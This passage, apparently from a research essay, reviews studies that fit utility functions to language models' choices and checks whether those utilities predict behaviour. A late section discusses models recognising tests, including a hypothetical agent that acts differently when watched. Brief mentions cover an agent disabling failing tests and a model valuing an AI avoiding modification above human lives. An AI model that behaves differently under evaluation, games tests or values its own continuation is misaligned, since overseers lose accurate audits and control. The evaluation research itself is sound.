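Across 747 experiments, O'Donoghue and colleagues could not rule out stable preferences in 80–90% of cases when they compared only these shares. They then ran a more powerful test, using data that linked each person's choices and valuations and assuming that preferences and noise are normally distributed. They rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data, but the differences had no consistent direction.

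Noise is a weaker explanation for the language models' failures, because Ford and colleagues compared average answers rather than shares, and errors that average out to zero would not make a model fail. The human results suggest that people would also fail a sufficiently powerful test, so it is more useful to compare the size of the models' errors with the size of people's errors on the same questions.

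### Option order and an irrelevant third option

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk. The models answered with a single letter. The researchers read the letters' probabilities from the logits for seven models and sampled repeated answers for most tests of the other five.

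Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, so all scored 1.000 for monotonicity. Most were also almost perfectly transitive. They did much worse on tests where a change should not have affected their choices.

| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Dominated third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
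| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

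In the test with identical options, A and B were the same portfolio. A score of 1 means the model gave each letter the same probability, and a score of 0 means it always picked the same letter. Even the best score, 0.836, corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42 between the two letters.

In the last test, the researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both others in return and risk. A score of 1 means that the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other stayed the same, and 0.122 means that they changed by a factor of about 15. Softmax choice with fixed values requires these odds to stay the same, but many other perturbed utility maximisers would change them. So a low score shows that the third option affected the model's choices, but not that the model violates cyclic monotonicity.

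Position mattered most when the options were close in value. When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, the seven models with visible logits never picked the same position in both orders. They did so in 14% of menus where more return came with more risk, and in 42% of menus designed to offer equally good options. Payments near a system's switching points therefore make a test more sensitive to order as well as more powerful.

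For the other tests, the researchers showed each menu in both orders and took half the difference between the two log-odds. This removes any advantage of the first position, even if the advantage varies between menus, as long as it doesn't depend on which portfolio comes first. Estimating a single average bias would have been less reliable, because Qwen 3 8B favoured the first option on average in one set of menus and the second in another.

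We can express the bias in units of expected return by dividing it by the model's weight on return. In four small models, position was worth roughly 1 to 4.5 percentage points of return. Position was worth more in all four when they wrote out their reasoning first, from about 2 points for Qwen 3 8B to 14 for Llama 3.1 8B. So reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the need to vary the order.

### Consistent answers under each wording

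The same study also compared three wordings of the question. Llama 3.1 8B remained at least 97.9% transitive under each, but its estimated aversion to risk changed enormously. The researchers used the utility function

$$V=\mu-\beta(\mu^2+\sigma^2),$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return in percent, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of returns (a measure of risk), and a higher $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. The estimate of $\beta$ was 0.0091 with the original wording, 0.0058 with a paraphrase and 0.00015 with a compact table.

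Suppose one portfolio has a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and another has 5% and 10%. With the original wording, their estimated utilities are 0.9 and 3.9, so the safer portfolio ranks higher. With the compact table, they are 9.8 and 5.0, so the riskier one ranks higher. A tester who used only one wording would have found nearly perfect transitivity and had no reason to suspect that the ranking depended on the wording. Estimates for other models varied less. For Gemma 4, $\beta$ stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050.

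Similar problems arise when value is measured in money. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, used models' choices at different prices to infer how much they would pay for features of hotel rooms. Paraphrasing the questions made these estimates vary widely.

### The task around the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their utilities stayed the same when they changed the language, syntax, framing or option labels, or set the questions in a software engineering context. They measured how strongly the utilities correlated across these versions. A high correlation supports a shared broad ranking, but it is a weak test of whether the gaps between utilities stay the same size. If a new wording doubled every gap, the correlation would still be 1.

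In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) embedded similar questions in realistic tasks. Five models chose between two outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no such task. They could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. The 50 outcomes included sums of money, deaths averted in different regions and an AI system avoiding shutdown. The researchers showed each model every pair 20 times in each setting, 10 times in each order, and fitted a separate utility function for each setting.

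The broad ranking barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. But on average, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system's modification above preventing one death in that region when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video blog script, and for none in the other settings.

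The exchange rates between outcomes changed more. To measure them, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to 0 and divided the utility of one outcome by that of another. How randomly the model chooses only multiplies all the utilities in a setting by the same factor, so it doesn't affect this ratio. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. This figure ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

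Some of that spread must be sampling error, since the largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest. A tester can estimate how much by running one setting five times and calculating the same figure. The researchers ran a similar check in another experiment, in which models compared countries on traits such as beauty and democracy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the setting significantly altered the answers in 37% of comparisons, paraphrasing in 10%, and changing the temperature in 5%, the rate expected from chance alone.

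It is less clear that the content of the options stayed the same. A model writing a Reddit post may be predicting what a Reddit user would choose, and Trhlik and colleagues don't try to separate such predictions from changes in the model's own preferences. Both matter to an auditor who wants to forecast what the model will do. But to learn what the model itself values, a tester has to decide whether "prevent a death" is the same option in an essay as in a video script.

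### Graded versions of the same option

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) kept the question the same and varied the strength of one option. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write seven versions of each statement, from least to most desirable, and kept 100 sets after an audit by GPT-5.5. Sixteen model configurations compared each version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. If a model has a stable ranking, a more desirable version should win at least as often as a less desirable one against the same statement.

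When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. When they instead compared each version with the unrelated statements, the share of wins rose or stayed level through all seven versions in only 59.5% of cases on average. This figure ranged from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained only to predict text, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Reasoning raised it for all three sizes of GPT-5.4 (from 25.3% to 58.2% for the smallest) but lowered it from 79.5% to 70.7% for another GLM-4.5 model.

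This measure is very strict, because a model fails if its share dips even slightly once. If the true shares for two neighbouring versions were 50% and 60%, 20 independent trials of each would put them in the wrong order about a fifth of the time. A model can also pass without responding to the versions at all, since a share that is always 0% never falls. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 were notably flat, which may partly explain its high score.

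Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise does not explain the failures, because the models usually gave nearly the same answer in all 20 trials and the failures were concentrated in some subjects, such as religion and personal freedom. The consistency across trials is good evidence, although the researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes repeated answers similar anyway. The concentration in some subjects is much weaker evidence, because religion had only one set of statements and personal freedom had three.

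### Noise, several utilities or no stable ranking

These failures could occur because the system makes random errors around one utility function, has a different utility function in each context, or has no stable ranking at all. A tester can separate these explanations by comparing single answers with choice probabilities, and results from one wording with results from several.

The system from the earlier example values debugging either 3 or 8 points more than translating, but what determines whether it is 3 or 8 now varies. The tester spreads the bonuses for translating evenly from 0 to 10 points and uses the same bonuses under two wordings. The table gives the total money pump per choice with unlimited data.

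| What determines whether the gap is 3 or 8 | Single answers, one wording | Choice probabilities, one wording | Choice probabilities, both wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, separately in every call | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| The wording | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Irrelevant details of each menu, the same way in every call | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

If a tester recorded one answer to each menu under each wording and pooled the answers, all three systems would score 0.31. The tester can identify the system with random errors by repeating every menu many times, because that system's choice probabilities fit one utility function. The tester can identify the system with two utility functions by analysing each wording separately.

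With fewer calls, the tester can shuffle the wording labels among the answers to each menu. The total money pump of single answers within each wording should be about the same with real and shuffled labels if the wording has no effect, and clearly lower with the real labels if each wording has its own utility function.

Random errors alone can't explain the published results. Most of the models that Ford and colleagues tested failed even when their answers were averaged, and the changes in Llama's aversion to risk appeared in logits, which have no sampling error. A separate utility function for each context fits both those changes and the differences between writing tasks well. But it doesn't explain why five models gave inconsistent answers to a single kind of question about offers, or why a better version of a statement sometimes won less often under one fixed wording.

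I think the evidence best supports a broad ranking that mostly holds across contexts, with gaps between options that vary in size by context and some inconsistency within each context. None of these studies used the full design in the table, so it is still uncertain how much each source contributes.

A tester who explains the choices with several utility functions, one for each context, should list the contexts before looking at the choices. Otherwise, the tester can always split contexts further until every record fits. The tester can then fit a utility function to half of the menus in each context and use it to predict the other half. If a function fitted to choices made in school essays predicts new choices in essays no better than one fitted to choices in news articles, there is little reason to give essays their own function.

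## Checking whether the recovered utility predicts other behaviour

A utility function that fits a system's past choices may not predict its other behaviour. To call it the system's objective, an auditor needs evidence that it also predicts choices on new menus, on other kinds of task and in situations where the choice has consequences. Utilities fitted to language models usually predict choices on new menus of the same kind well. They predict behaviour on other tasks less reliably, and they seem to have little effect on how well a model performs.

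### Predicting menus the tester set aside

The tester divides the menus into, say, four groups, fits a utility function to the choices in three groups and predicts those in the fourth. Repeating this for each group gives a prediction for every menu. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, used this procedure to study how language models play economic games. They kept all repeats of a scenario in the same group, because otherwise a prediction could succeed just by repeating answers already used in the fitting.

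If the record satisfies cyclic monotonicity, the tester can use it to predict which options the system might choose from a new menu. These are the options whose choice could be added to the record without violating the condition. In the earlier example with tasks A, B and C, an offer of 5 points for C left only one possible choice, but an offer of 3.25 points left two. The tester should report how many options the predictions leave open, since a prediction that allows every option is always right.

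A high success rate means little without a baseline. Two simple baselines are that the system always picks the best-paid task, and that it always picks the task it chose most often in the menus used for fitting. Suppose the menus have two tasks each, the better baseline is right 80% of the time and the fitted utility is right 85% of the time. If the system gives its usual answer to each menu only 90% of the time, no prediction can beat 90%, so the utility function has achieved half of the possible improvement. The tester can estimate this ceiling by repeating menus. (Two answers to the same menu would agree only 82% of the time, so the rate of agreement understates the ceiling.)

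Counting correct predictions also ignores the predicted probabilities, as in the earlier example of a utility function that gives an option a 55% chance when the model picks it 95% of the time. A better score is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the utility function gave to the option the system picked. Here the score is 0.61, which is not much better than the 0.69 from guessing 50% every time and far from the 0.20 from using the true probabilities.

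### Predicting other kinds of task

A harder test leaves out a whole type of task. Abels and colleagues had three open-weight models answer fifteen sets of questions that measure preferences, such as how to divide money with another person or how much to give up for an environmental cause. The models also played three games against a partner whose strategy was stated in the prompt. In one game, each token a player contributed lowered that player's own earnings but raised the two players' total.

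With no instructions about what to value, all three models weighted their own and the other person's money about equally in the questions, but they gave almost no weight to the partner's money in every game. Abels and colleagues then used the utilities fitted to the questions to predict choices in the last round of each game, where there were no later rounds to plan for. In all three games, the models earned more for themselves than predicted.

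Utilities fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. This is weaker evidence of stable preferences than it might seem, because the researchers also carried over estimates of the model's habits, such as a tendency to repeat its previous move. The games also resembled each other more than they resembled the questions.

Explicit instructions made the preferences more consistent but did not remove the differences. When a prompt told the models to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment averaged 0.95 out of 1 in the questions and 0.99 in a game about avoiding a collective loss. In a game about sharing a limited resource, it was only 0.42.

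### Separating wrong beliefs from misaligned preferences

When outcomes are uncertain, a prediction can also fail because the system's beliefs differed from what the tester assumed. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, estimated beliefs and preferences together. They used the diagnosis tasks and models from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, and again asked the models separately for the probability $p$ that a patient is ill and for a decision.

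Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed illness and $c_D$ the cost of deferring. The expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ for diagnosing the illness, $p\,c_{FN}$ for ruling it out and $c_D$ for deferring. The researchers assumed that the model follows the softmax rule and found the costs that made its decisions most likely. The overall scale of the costs can't be separated from the amount of randomness in the decisions, so only the ratios between the costs are meaningful.

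They then calculated how often each model made the decision with the lowest expected cost, once using the costs estimated from its decisions and once using the costs it reported when asked.

| Model | Reported costs | Estimated costs | Estimated costs, with the true risk in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
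| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

The models' own descriptions of their priorities were a poor guide to their decisions. But the estimated costs had an advantage, because Yamin and colleagues tested them on the same decisions used to estimate them. With only three costs to fit, that overlap probably matters less than the lack of a simple baseline. In some settings the models almost always deferred, and a very low cost of deferring would explain that behaviour almost perfectly. I would want to know how often each model made its most common decision before calling 82% coherent.

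Once the tester has the model's beliefs and the losses it assigns to errors, a simulation can show how much each contributes to bad decisions. Suppose a user considers a missed illness four times as bad as a false alarm. Without the option to defer, the best policy is to diagnose the illness whenever the risk is above 20%. The model's decisions imply that it treats the two errors as equally bad, so it diagnoses the illness only when it estimates the risk to be above 50%. It sees 100 patients whose risk is 30%, which it estimates correctly, and 100 whose risk is 60%, which it estimates as 40%. The table gives the total loss by the user's standard, with a false alarm counting as 1.

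| Beliefs | Costs guiding the decision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model's | The model's | 360 |
| The model's | The user's | 110 |
| True risks | The model's | 160 |
| True risks | The user's | 110 |

Correcting the preferences would remove 69% of the loss, and correcting the beliefs would remove 56%. The shares add up to more than 100% because either correction would fix the decisions about the second group of patients. Each share measures the benefit of making that correction alone, so an auditor shouldn't present them as a division of the blame.

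Yamin and colleagues compared such simulations with the actual effects of changing the prompt. When they told the models which costs to use, the predicted and actual reductions in cost had a correlation of 0.56. When they supplied the true risks, the correlation was −0.26, so the simulation did not help predict where better information would improve decisions.

Re-estimating the costs from the decisions made under the new prompts raised the correlations to 0.91 and 0.75. The re-estimated costs explain those decisions only after the fact, since the tester needs the new decisions to calculate them. They do suggest why the second prediction failed. Supplying a probability made the models less willing to defer, which changed their apparent preferences as well as their information.

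Telling a model what to value also had unreliable effects. The estimated cost ratios usually moved towards the requested ones, but moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 25% with minimal effort. DeepSeek-R1's ratios moved the wrong way most often, and Llama's were the most likely to overshoot.

### Stated principles and particular choices

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the general principles models state with their choices in particular scenarios. They asked models 23 general questions, each phrased ten ways, and then presented related scenarios, changing one detail at a time. For example, a model first says whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then decides whether an autonomous car should swerve to save five pedestrians if swerving would hit one other person, and whether it should if swerving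 would hit two.

The share of answers favouring a principle differed between the general question and the scenarios by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that always endorsed the principle in the general question but chose at random in the scenarios would have a difference of 0.5.

But some of the questions don't measure the same thing in both parts. One asks whether people care more about looks than money in a partner, and then has the model choose a partner while playing a character. A model could correctly describe what most people want and still give the character different tastes. Wang and colleagues also object that the scenarios were hypothetical, so the choices had no consequences for the model. Gu and colleagues' study is good evidence that a general statement is a poor substitute for observing choices, but it doesn't show how the models would act.

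### Do preferred outcomes make a model work harder?

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models' preferences predict their behaviour in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They asked five frontier models to compare 72 possible donation recipients and then, in separate conversations, to advise a user on where to donate. The rankings from the two tasks correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often when asked about recipients they ranked low. These predictions are impressive, but advising a user to donate to one recipient over another is close to stating the preference again.

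The effects mostly disappeared when the recipients served only as an incentive to perform well. The models answered reading questions, and the prompt said each correct answer would help the user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear effect. The most affected model improved only from 88.9% to 89.5%. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, although they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

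In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes such as political policies or saving the lives of people from different countries. These utilities predicted 94.4% of choices on held-out pairs. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, notes disturbing patterns in the utilities, such as much higher values for atheists and Muslims than for Christians. An auditor would want to know whether such rankings affect anything the models do besides answer questions about them.

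The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. In the prompt, the researchers told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. The researchers compared a model's work for an outcome it ranked high with its work for one it ranked low. Three language models judged the quality without seeing the promised outcomes.

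| Comparison | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the high-ranked outcomes ran from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect was small. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit. The appeal for effort helped in 25 of them, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it. Larger differences in utility did not help either, and a promise to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than no promise.

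An agent that maximised the fitted utility would have worked harder when good work made a valuable outcome more likely. The models may not have believed the promise, though they did respond to harmful outcomes in the same format. Training not to help with harm might explain that response even if the models have no general tendency to pursue outcomes they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the latest frontier models, so stronger systems might behave differently. *Artificial Effort* (2026) also found that mentioning incentives had no consistent effect on models' accuracy.

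Preferences can influence a model's choices even when it has been asked to ignore them. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to rate 100 leisure activities and later to pick one at random from each of several pairs. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. When the model could use the current time as a source of randomness, the correlation was still 0.53, because it often chose the rule for interpreting the time after seeing it. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation was 0.14. Two Claude models showed no such bias at their highest reasoning setting.

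In another task, a user asked for an accurate estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and said that an estimate on one side of a threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause. Most models shifted their estimates towards the side that triggered the donation. Betley and colleagues report from an exploratory experiment that models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. The studies suggest that preferences affect what a model picks or reports more reliably than they affect how well it writes.

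### When the system recognises a test

All these predictions could fail outside the laboratory if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose that, during tests, a coding agent stops when asked unless continuing would earn at least 20 extra points. In ordinary use, it continues unless stopping would earn at least 5 extra points. If every menu looks like a test, its choices satisfy cyclic monotonicity and predict new test menus perfectly. The tester concludes that stopping is worth 20 points more to the agent than continuing, but in ordinary use it is worth 5 points less.

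Some models' internal states differ between tests and ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared the activations of six open models on 16 pairs of prompts and used the average difference as a detector. On separate datasets, the detector worked best in the middle or later layers of five models. In the sixth, it worked only in the first few layers when applied to the last token of the prompt. Such a detector may respond to the usual format of test questions, so its success doesn't prove that the model believes it is being tested.

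*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that models' internal states usually revealed more about whether a prompt was a test than their answers did. Changing this test-related signal in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B shifted the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while random changes had no such effect. In three other models, changing the signal in only one layer had little effect. So at least one small model's safety behaviour depends on this signal, but this doesn't show that the model was deliberately hiding anything.

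To check whether a system chooses differently when it recognises a test, a tester can use the pooled test for context effects, presenting each menu both as an obvious test and as part of realistic work. A violation that appears only in the pooled record doesn't show that the system recognised the test, because the realistic task may have changed its choices for other reasons. If there is no violation, the system may still have recognised both versions as tests. Logs of ordinary use are a better check if the system faced the same options there and its choices took effect.

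### What else an objective might require

One view is that a system's objective is the utility function that best predicts its behaviour across a wide range of situations. Wang and colleagues similarly treat preferences as stable dispositions to choose, partly to avoid the question of whether AI systems feel anything. We often talk about organisations this way. If a company keeps buying its competitors, we can say it wants to dominate the market without finding that desire in any one person. Likewise, an agent that reliably disables failing tests is a problem for its users whatever goes on inside it.

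The opposing view is that an objective must help cause the behaviour. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* notes that many philosophers think of desires as evaluative representations that drive behaviour. Such a representation would encode how good an option is for the system, rather than a descriptive fact such as whether the option is a maths problem.

I think the predictive view is enough for forecasting choices in situations like those already tested. The cause of the choices matters more when conditions change. A system that avoids deleting files because it represents data loss as bad may also avoid a new command that destroys data, while a system that has only learned to avoid certain commands may not. Evidence about the system's internals might also help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's reward from its way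 of pursuing it.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such a cause in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They fitted utilities to a model's choices between tasks, then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's activations, to predict those utilities. They tested whether the probe predicted preferences for new tasks, whether its output changed when the model's preferences changed, and whether manipulating this sum altered the model's choices.

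For Gemma 3 27B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the utilities of new tasks, and at 0.83 for tasks on a topic missing from the probe's training data. The probe normally scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, but this order reversed when a prompt gave the model an evil persona. A similar probe trained on another network's representation of the text did not show this reversal, which suggests that Gemma's probe captured more than the content of the conversation. When the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations for the first task and subtracted it for the second, the model's chance of picking the first task rose to about 99%. Reversing the signs lowered it to about 1%, and random directions had no effect.

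This is good evidence that the direction can control which task Gemma picks, but weaker evidence that Gemma normally chooses by comparing tasks along it, because a strong artificial change may work in a way that ordinary differences don't. Prediction alone would have been weaker evidence still, since in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, even a probe on the version of Gemma without assistant training correlated at 0.63 with the assistant's preferences. Gilg and colleagues also found no clear set of preferences shared by all personas, so an auditor would have to specify which persona's objective the probe measures.

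Payments would allow a closer check of whether utility is quasi-linear, meaning that the model adds a task's value to its payment. If it is, an extra point should change the internal estimate by the same amount whatever the task and however many points the task already earns. Changing the estimate directly by that amount should then affect choices as much as an extra point does. A tester could also check whether the same change affects the model's advice and the quality of its work. If it affected only choices between tasks, that would be evidence that the estimate is part of a mechanism for choosing tasks rather than the objective of the whole system.
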